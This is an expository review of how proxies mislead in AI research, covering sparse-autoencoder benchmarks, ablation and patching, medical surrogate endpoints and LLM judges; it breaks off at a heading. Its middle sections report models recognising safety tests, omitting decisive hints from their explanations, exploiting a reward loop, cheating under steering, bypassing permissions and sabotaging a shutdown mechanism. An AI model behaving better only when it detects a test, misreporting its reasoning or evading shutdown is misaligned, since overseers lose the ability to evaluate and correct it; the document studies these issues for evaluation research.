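Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of SAE tests, again using artificial data with known features, and included a perfect SAE built from the true features. In one test, *spurious correlation removal*, researchers train a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male, then switch off the latents for one of them and measure how much of the confusion disappears. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64).

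In Chanin's audit, tests that train a classifier on a few latents tracked feature recovery much better. But most SAEs scored above 0.99 on the easiest version, while their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He also compared four closely related designs on Gemma-2-2B, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

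### Simple baselines and the case for discovery

Researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler tools. Chanin cites a study in which probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were wrong or the inputs had shifted. In another, steering a model's behaviour with SAEs worked less well than prompting the model or adding to its activations the average difference between activations for two kinds of text. The second result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply that, judging by its title, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

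*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by arguing that they are more promising for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting or steering known ones. When the concept is known, the researcher supplies it, so a method that uses labels has an advantage. An auditor might use an SAE to look for unsuspected features that bias a model's decisions, and a health researcher might use one to look for new predictors of illness.

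This defence answers the comparisons with simple baselines but only partly answers the tests on random networks. A health researcher who finds a promising pattern in medical notes can check it against new patients, and it does not matter whether the network used the pattern. An auditor needs to know whether the model's decisions depend on the feature, which requires changing the feature and seeing whether the decisions change.

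### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* switches off part of a network, usually by replacing its activations with zero or with their average, and measures how the output changes. *Activation patching* instead replaces the activations with those from a run on a different input. The fact-editing test above uses patching to replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model continues "Paris is in" with "Japan" but still gives French as the language of Paris.

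Both methods give causal evidence, but about a network that the researcher has altered. In the review example, ablating the first unit leaves only the second, so the output becomes *s* − *f*. A formal positive review now scores 0, and an informal one scores 2. Formality affects the output of the altered network, although it had no effect on the output of the intact one.

An average effect can also hide opposite effects. Suppose one component of a network always adds 2 to the score for "yes" on yes-or-no questions. If the right answer is "no", ablating the component increases the right answer's lead by 2. If the right answer is "yes", it reduces the lead by 2. On a test with equal numbers of both, the average effect is

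$\tfrac{1}{2}(+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$

and the component appears to do nothing, although it shifts every answer. If three quarters of the right answers are "no", the average becomes +1, and removing the component looks like an improvement. The researcher could discover this by reporting the two groups separately, or by measuring the lead of "yes" over "no", which falls by 2 on every question.

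Patching can even activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose an input has a property *x*, which is 1 or −1, and a layer has three units:

$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x$

The output is $h_3 + 2h_2$. It does not depend on the first unit, and the second is always 0, so *x* affects the output only through the third. A researcher now patches the average of the first two units from an input with *x* = −1 into a run with *x* = 1, leaving the difference between those two units unchanged.

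| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source of the patch | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patched run | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The average falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the output changes to exactly what the other input would have produced. This happens because the patch pushes the second unit to a value that it never takes on normal inputs. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores *x* in the average of the first two units and uses it from there. Patching each unit separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch alone changes the output.

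Ablating a component can also leave the output unchanged even when the network uses that component. If the output is the larger of two units' values and both are 1, switching off either unit leaves the output at 1, and only switching off both brings it to 0. So a null result from ablating one component is weak evidence that the network does not use it, unless the researcher has also looked for backups.

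### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often make stronger claims about a network's internal workings than their methods support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Evidence | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
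|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

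On this view, probes, automatic interpretability scores and SAE training provide only observational evidence. Ablation and patching provide evidence from intervention, as does *steering*, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, researchers can use it to control politeness, but they can't conclude from this that the model itself uses that direction to represent politeness, since the direction may combine several concepts.

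Even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of sparse autoencoder that provably recovers separate concepts if they vary in suitable ways across the training data. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them, and the researcher needs texts in which one changes without the other.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, in which 53.5% of the claims used language that could imply more than the method supports. The figure drops to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as claims that no other circuit exists. The rate was highest in papers about finding circuits, at 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%. Language models classified the claims, and when seven of them repeated the classification, they agreed only moderately. The coding scheme also treated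 "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the property. Joshi and colleagues accept this and say their figures measure how readers might misunderstand a paper, not whether its findings are wrong.

Some researchers object that causal precision matters less than usefulness. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Neel Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks on which success would advance an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is weak evidence of progress toward the goal unless researchers can rule out explanations that would work on the task and fail elsewhere. A company can use a probe to flag suspicious conversations even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, but deleting a feature to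 remove a behaviour works only if the feature causes that behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues' strict line between intervention and counterfactual evidence is also open to question. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one activation and holding any random choices fixed, and compare the results. In the yes-or-no example, this comparison would show whether the effect on each question is +2 or −2. Joshi and colleagues reply in part that a counterfactual also requires specifying what stays fixed, and they list the question of when patching gives the counterfactual answer as open. The three-unit example supports their caution, because the rerun correctly shows what the patch does on that prompt but not that the second unit is always 0 in normal use.

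## Models that recognise tests and report on themselves

Patching can push a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, and a safety test can have much the same effect on a language model. If the model detects signs that a conversation is a test, it may behave differently from how it would with a customer. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. Because of it, they look for evidence beyond test scores, including the model's own account of its behaviour in its written reasoning or its answers to questions. But that account is a proxy too, for the computation that produced the behaviour.

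### How recognising a test changes the score

Developers run safety tests to learn a model's *disposition*, meaning how it tends to behave in ordinary use. The scored behaviour has at least two causes:

- features of the test → the model treats the situation as a test → scored behaviour
- disposition → scored behaviour

Suppose a model behaves well in a share *d* of the situations it takes for ordinary use and a share *t* of those it takes for tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the test prompts, its score is

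$S = r\,t + (1 - r)\,d$

Suppose *d* is 0.70 and *t* is 0.98. A version that recognises 10% of the prompts as tests scores about 0.73, and one that recognises 60% scores about 0.87. If neither mistakes customers for testers, both treat customers the same, even though the second looks much safer.

Dropping the runs in which the model recognised the test does not recover *d*, because the features that make a test recognisable can also affect behaviour directly. For example, a far-fetched scenario in which a model could sabotage its own replacement looks like a test and also offers an unusual temptation. Dropping the runs in which the model recognised the test would therefore leave mostly milder scenarios.

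It is hard to guess which features give a test away. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measured how changes to a test environment affected how often Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models spontaneously mentioned being tested. Threats, and conflicts between the model's goals and people's, mostly had the expected effect, but it was no larger than 2:1. The researchers had expected a larger effect because the models discussed these features at length.

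### Spoken awareness and internal signals

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If *r* rose by as much in the example above, the score would go up by about five points with no change in disposition. But counting mentions cannot show whether the model recognised more tests or only wrote down more of what it recognised.

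Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared spoken awareness of tests with a probe's readings in six open models. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two prompts in a pair gave a direction, and the probe scored new prompts by their position along it. They tested the probe on real user conversations and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. They report an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, and guessing gives 0.5.

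The models rarely said anything about being tested. Another language model scored 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model for signs of test awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Within each model, the rank correlation between the probe's reading and this score stayed below 0.19 at every layer. For four of the six models, even the highest correlation was no better than those from random directions.

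The study's design would have kept the correlation low in any case, because nearly all the responses had the same spoken score and the prompts, which all came from one benchmark, may not have differed much in how test-like they were. The probe's success is also less clear than it looks, because the ordinary and test prompts differed in topic, style and length. Still, a model's silence about being tested is clearly poor evidence that it has not recognised the test.

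Asking models directly whether they are being tested can also give misleading results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reworded questions that ask a model to tell tests from real use. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but its activations still contained the information, since a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. When the researchers swapped the formats of test and ordinary conversations, the best AUROC for the models' own judgements was only 0.622, so much of their apparent awareness was sensitivity to format.

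### Steering a model's sense of being tested

Heidari and colleagues intervened on awareness by steering four models' activations towards the test end of their probe's direction. On the scale from 0 to 3, average spoken awareness rose by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, often returned empty answers. Steering the other way had little effect, because the models hardly mentioned tests to begin with.

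This shows that the direction affects what models write about tests, but it doesn't show whether the direction affects the behaviour that safety tests measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* provides some evidence on that. In models with about 8 billion weights, steering changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points and lowered the AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones by 0.123, while random directions had no effect.

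The comparison with random directions rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but the awareness direction might also represent caution or suspicion of the user. If a model complies with more harmful requests after researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, it may have refused them earlier because it recognised the test, or the steering may have weakened its caution. Steering the model in conversations that it already treats as real would help to separate these explanations, because removing test awareness should change nothing there.

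Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, raises a similar difficulty. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) re-examines steering experiments whose results Anthropic attributed to negative emotions that push the model to "stop and think". One of the directions that had this effect was "perfectionist", a personality trait. In related work, steering with a "desperation" direction increased cheating, although the model's output showed no sign of desperation. The directions may have changed how the model interpreted its situation rather than anything like an emotion.

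In its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also uses readings of the models' internals to look for awareness that the models do not state. There is no known right answer to check the readings against in these cases, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*.

### What models leave out of their explanations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read it as a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers usually test whether this record is accurate by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate record should mention the hint.

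Karvonen and colleagues ran such an experiment on two open models in 2026. Some prompts were exam questions with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Others were posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, followed by the user's own view. The researchers sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without. They counted the hint as decisive if it raised the share of matching answers by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if it changed that share by at most 15. In 150 cases of each kind, they then asked the model why it had given its answer. They repeated the test after training each model on explanations of its own past behaviour.

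| Model | Exam questions: named the hint when decisive / irrelevant | Moral judgements: named the hint when decisive / irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59% / 58% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 70% / 29% | 61% / 31% |

Without the training, both models usually failed to mention a hint that had decided their answer. The trained Qwen3-8B mentioned hints far more often, but it did so almost as often when the hints had not affected its answer as when they had decided it. Counting only the cases where a hint decided the answer would have made this look like a large gain in honesty.

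The models gave these explanations after answering, with written reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B still sometimes failed to identify what caused its answer. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned how popular the show was. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

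Defenders of written reasoning can reply that these tasks are too easy, because a model can follow a hint or choose the first item on a list without writing anything down. If a task needs more steps than the model can carry out internally, it has to write down intermediate results and use them. For example, if a model can multiply large numbers only by writing out partial products, a reader can learn something from those products about how it got its answer. A model that leaves out a hint on an easy task may therefore still write informative reasoning on a hard one. But this reply applies only to the steps the model had to write down, and the text could still leave out why the model chose one plan over another.

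### Hidden reasoning steps during training

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether reasoning steps drive the answer. Their main task gives a model a set of statements that link concepts in a chain, then asks which of two concepts can be reached from a starting point. For 405 problems, they changed the links so that the other concept became the right answer, and checked the new answer with a search program. They measured *counterfactual responsiveness*, the share of originally correct answers that switched to the new correct answer after the edit.

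A small model trained to write out its steps switched in 72.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the same design trained to answer directly. This fits the reply above, since the model that wrote out its steps was far more likely to follow the path.

Jin and colleagues were mainly interested in *latent reasoning*, in which a model feeds its internal activations back into itself instead of writing out steps. One training method, COCONUT, starts with written steps and replaces them with hidden ones in stages of a few epochs each. When the number of hidden steps increased from two to three, accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The share of problems that the model got right both before and after the edit, which is the product of accuracy and responsiveness, fell from about 51% to 26%.

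Late in training, the model was right on 96.8% of problems after edits that left the answer unchanged, but on only 20.9% after edits that reversed it, so the edits had not simply confused it. When the researchers kept the model at two hidden steps for six more epochs, the drop in responsiveness came six epochs later. This is good evidence that replacing the written steps, rather than more training alone, caused the drop.

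They also replaced all the hidden states with noise and checked whether the answer changed. On the concept task, the answer changed less often as training went on, so the hidden steps were losing their influence. On school mathematics, their influence fell during training when the model chose between two answers and rose when it had to produce a number, though the comparison involved separately trained models. A plausible explanation is that two options leave more room for shortcuts.

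The result also depends on the kind of replacement. In a larger model trained with another method, replacement with noise changed 1.4% of the answers, but replacement with zeros changed 36.9%. The models in these experiments had at most about a billion weights, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could respond to the edits through a shortcut. Their results still show that rising accuracy is not evidence that a model is relying more on its reasoning steps.

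### CHIVE and the test of prediction

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen and colleagues, working in a research programme at Anthropic, built a system called CHIVE to test explanations this way on behaviour that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
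2. Have a second language model flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sample new responses and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a language model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Google's Gemma-3-27B described a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Removing the rest of the program made no difference, so the input names seem to have caused the mistake.

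The researchers used these experiments to assess interpretability tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. A change in the behaviour's rate counted as substantial if it was at least 50 points, and as not substantial if it was at most 15. In some runs, Opus could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists active features. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

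| AUROC | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools did affect Opus's predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. The autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included a causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 effective edits.

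The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead. In one task, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

These results have limits. Predictors could read activations but not steer or patch them, because that would come close to running the experiment itself. This rule excludes the interpretability methods that give the best causal evidence. The main dataset includes only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause, although the result was the same on all 4,433 claims. The best possible score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. CHIVE also tests explanations in terms of the prompt, so an accurate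 account of the network's internal workings might not improve predictions. The same kinds of tool did help in earlier studies of models trained to hide a particular habit.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss its implications for Anthropic's safety reports. In one report, Anthropic claims that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it seen doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive, though the tools may work better on behaviour more sophisticated than coding mistakes. They add that, for most case studies in the reports, Anthropic does not state how much a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

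CHIVE can also test whether models have special knowledge of themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour, and it learned to do this about as well as Opus 4.8. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Qwen had learned facts about its behaviour that any model could learn, so its accuracy was no sign of introspection. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE to produce training data from a newer Qwen model.

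### Claims about values and intent

Some researchers ask models about their values or preferences, then have to infer from the answers what the models will do. A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter compares the possible difference between what a model says and does to the gap between people's stated preferences and their choices. One benchmark for concern about animals asks whether a traveller to Thailand should choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. According to the post, the two options appear together online mostly in texts by animal advocates. A model could therefore give the approved answer by completing a familiar pattern, without recognising the question as a test or caring about animals in other situations.

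The post recommends measuring a model's habits in realistic settings instead of its general values. Its argument is stronger than its data, a correlation across six models that it calls weak evidence. As counterevidence, it mentions *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. This suggests that some dispositions are fairly general, but the original evidence came from simple dialogues, so it does not show how far those dispositions extend.

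Researchers can also compare a model's behaviour directly with its own description of it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let Claude Sonnet 4 move between virtual rooms for rewards. In several runs, the model collected extra rewards by repeatedly "moving" to the room it was already in. It sometimes described this behaviour clearly and sometimes not at all.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that claims about deception, self-preservation and other human-like motives often go beyond the evidence. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what harm follows, and why the model does it. A claim about intent needs evidence of why, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which could look like self-preservation,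 but a follow-up study traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

In their own experiments, two probes for deception often raised false alarms on sarcasm and on translations of a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. In a study of emergent misalignment, they rescored the same responses with different judging models and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and the judge still labelled 5.88% of its coherent answers misaligned. Researchers who find a rate of 6% after harmful training would therefore need a baseline like this before attributing the result to the harmful content.

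One objection to this demand for evidence is that waiting could be dangerous. If a model does intend to deceive people, a missed warning could do far more harm than a false alarm, and calls for more evidence have delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that a record of troubling behaviour can justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting before anyone knows its cause, but they reject describing the cause as settled. This answer is convincing for modest precautions. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to withhold a model, because the decision may depend on whether the behaviour would continue outside the test, and the company may have to decide before anyone can establish the cause.

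## Changing or optimising a proxy without improving the target

A company that retrains a troubling model will usually repeat the old tests and release the new version if its scores improve. The scores then serve as a surrogate for the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Medical researchers have studied surrogates for decades, because a laboratory measurement may be ready in weeks, while a trial that measures survival can take years.

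### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Doctors therefore expected that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed them well, and US regulators approved all three for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had tested whether they prolonged life.

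The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had joined by March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to receive the drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient whose survival the trial compared.

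| After an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

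Suppressing the extra beats should have made no difference to survival if they were only a sign of a damaged heart. The additional deaths suggest that the drugs also harmed the heart in some way that did not involve the extra beats, though the investigators could not say how.

Fleming and DeMets found similar failures across medicine. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which left total mortality 1% higher. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol thus correctly indicated fewer total deaths with simvastatin, but not with the older treatments as a group.

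### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. To make this workable, he requires that once researchers know the surrogate, the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. With A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome,

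$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S)$

(Prentice stated the condition in terms of death rates over time, with S as the patient's whole history up to each moment.) The surrogate must also provide some information about the outcome, or the condition would be worthless.

If the criterion had held in the heart trial, patients with the same heart rhythm would have died at the same rate on the drugs as on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats tend to live longer, so the drugs should then have reduced deaths. The drugs increased deaths instead, so the criterion almost certainly failed.

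Prentice also considers whether trials of mammography could count diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be neither too narrow nor too broad. If it is too narrow, some women outside the category will still die of breast cancer, possibly at different rates with and without screening. If it is too broad, screened women in the category may have more treatable tumours than unscreened women in it.

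Whether a measurement meets the criterion depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Likewise, how much people smoke may be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of health education but useless in a trial of a preventive drug. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that works for comparing model sizes may not work for comparing fine-tuning methods.

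### The surrogate paradox

Suppose that the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, and that a change A harms the outcome by another route:

$Y = 0.8S - 2A$

A is 1 with the change and 0 without it. If the change raises the surrogate S by 1, it adds 0.8 to the outcome Y through S and subtracts 2 directly, so Y falls by 1.2. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this a *surrogate paradox*, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

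VanderWeele (2013) points out in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that a strong correlation between a proxy and its target does not guarantee that improving the proxy will improve the target. In the example, suppose that half the patients receive the change and that S otherwise has a variance of 4 between patients. S and Y then correlate at 0.82 across all patients, and perfectly within both the treated and untreated groups.

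This surrogate violates Prentice's criterion, because at any value of S the treated patients are 2 units worse off. Chen and colleagues show that the paradox can also occur with surrogates that satisfy the formal criteria. For instance, suppose Y depends only on S, and is 0, 9 and 10 when S is 0, 1 and 3. Without treatment, every patient has an S of 1 and a Y of 9. With treatment, half of them drop to an S of 0 and half rise to 3. Average S rises from 1 to 1.5, while average Y falls from 9 to 5. Prentice's criterion holds exactly, since the treatment affects Y only through S. The criterion guarantees that a difference in the outcome shows up as some difference in the surrogate, but not that the two averages move in the same direction.

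Statisticians have since proposed many other causal criteria. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Balcıoğlu and colleagues (2026) object that most of these criteria are *unidentifiable*, meaning that the available data cannot show whether they hold.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to score another's answers. The score is a surrogate for something harder to measure, such as expert opinion or user satisfaction. It does not cause that outcome, since both depend on the answer. A new version of a model can therefore score higher by changing features that raise the score, such as length or flattery, without helping users more.

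Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose to correct the scores and then check the correction for each new model:

1. The cheap judge scores all the answers.
2. A more trusted source, which they call the *oracle*, labels a small random share of the current model's answers.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the oracle's label from the judge's score and, in the recommended version, the length of the answer.
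4. The developer applies this prediction to the new model's answers and averages the results.
5. The oracle labels a further 50 to 200 of the new model's answers, to test whether the predictions are still right on average.

The third step uses *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose four judge scores each have the same number of answers, and their average oracle labels, in order of score, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.45, which keeps the overall average at 0.475. Including length matters because judges often prefer longer answers regardless of quality.

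Let *f*(S, X) be the predicted label for an answer with judge score S and other recorded features X, such as length. The prediction error Y − *f*(S, X) is the *residual*, and the final step tests whether its mean is zero for the new model:

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,Y - f(S, X)\,] = 0$

If the mean residual is zero, the new model's average predicted label equals its average true label. Prentice's criterion is stricter. Here it would mean that answers with the same score and length are equally good on average, and equally variable in quality, whichever model wrote them. The mean residual can be zero even when this is false. For example, the predictions might be 0.1 too high on mathematics and 0.1 too low on creative writing, and these errors would cancel in a test set with equal numbers of both. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately at different levels of the score,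 which can reveal some of these cancellations.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) describes a related problem in the experiments that websites run on their users, where an early signal such as clicks stands in for long-term use. It cites a Netflix study in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with results after 63 days. In Amudala's own simulated experiments on a video service, the best early signals gave the right overall direction 97% of the time but pointed the other way in 68% of comparisons within groups of users.

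A developer can test the weaker condition with a few labels, but a small test can miss a bias. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 100 of them is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction. A new model could pass the test with a bias of 0.03, which would matter if it appeared to beat the old model by 0.02.

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, was the oracle. They compared five systems: a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same model with another random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a Llama model with 405 billion weights, and a system that gave deliberately poor answers. The table averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled answers.

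| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated, with length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a system's quality (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value | 0% | About 95% |

With labels for 5% of the answers, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order at about a fourteenth of the cost of using the oracle throughout. But calibration improved the estimates of quality much more than it improved the ranking, which the raw scores already got mostly right. (One of the ten pairs compares a model with a copy of itself, so the order there means little.)

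Three of the four new systems passed the test for a zero mean residual. The deliberately unhelpful one failed, because the calibrated judge overestimated its quality by 0.31. The method then does not report a quality figure for that system, although Landesberg and Narayan say its place in the ranking remained valid. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge its own code, used automatic tests to establish the true result, and again found a significant bias in the mean residual.

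Calibration depends on the mix of answers in the data used to fit it. In a separate comparison of pairs of answers, the first answer won about half the time in the test data. The estimates were 0.14 too low when it won 30% of the time in the calibration data, and 0.14 too high when it won 70%. An older method, which corrects for the judge's rates of false positives and false negatives, stayed almost unbiased, but it was much less precise than calibration when the two sets of data matched.

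The main results show that a cheap language model can predict the scores of an expensive one. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano both overrate a certain style, the residuals will not reveal it, and users may still be worse off. In practice, Landesberg and Narayan intend the oracle to be human raters or business results, which would make the test more informative.

### Choosing the highest score

A proxy can mislead without anyone changing how a model behaves. Suppose that a developer trains several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let the target T vary between candidates as a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), and let the score be P = T + *e*, where *e* is an independent error with the same distribution. Since T and *e* are interchangeable, each accounts for half of any observed score on average:

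$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = p/2$

A candidate that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2. Picking the highest score favours candidates with high target values, but also candidates whose scores were raised by chance, and that chance gain does not carry over to the next test.

The same developer's scoring code might also have a bug that adds 100 points to one candidate in 1,000, regardless of ability. The last column shows how this bug affects the expected result.

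| Candidates | Winner's score, no bug | Winner's target, no bug | Winner's target, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

Without the bug, a larger search widens the gap between score and target, but the target keeps improving. With it, searching 1,000 candidates gives a worse result than searching 100, because the highest-scoring candidate is more likely than not to have the bug.

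Errors with a *heavy-tailed* distribution have a similar effect at every scale. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 less than once in 10²² draws, whereas an error whose chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*² exceeds 10 once in 100 draws. If a candidate's score is far above 10, a large error almost certainly explains it, and the candidate's ability is probably close to average. A moderately high score is still informative, since an able candidate could plausibly earn it.

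### When the error depends on the target

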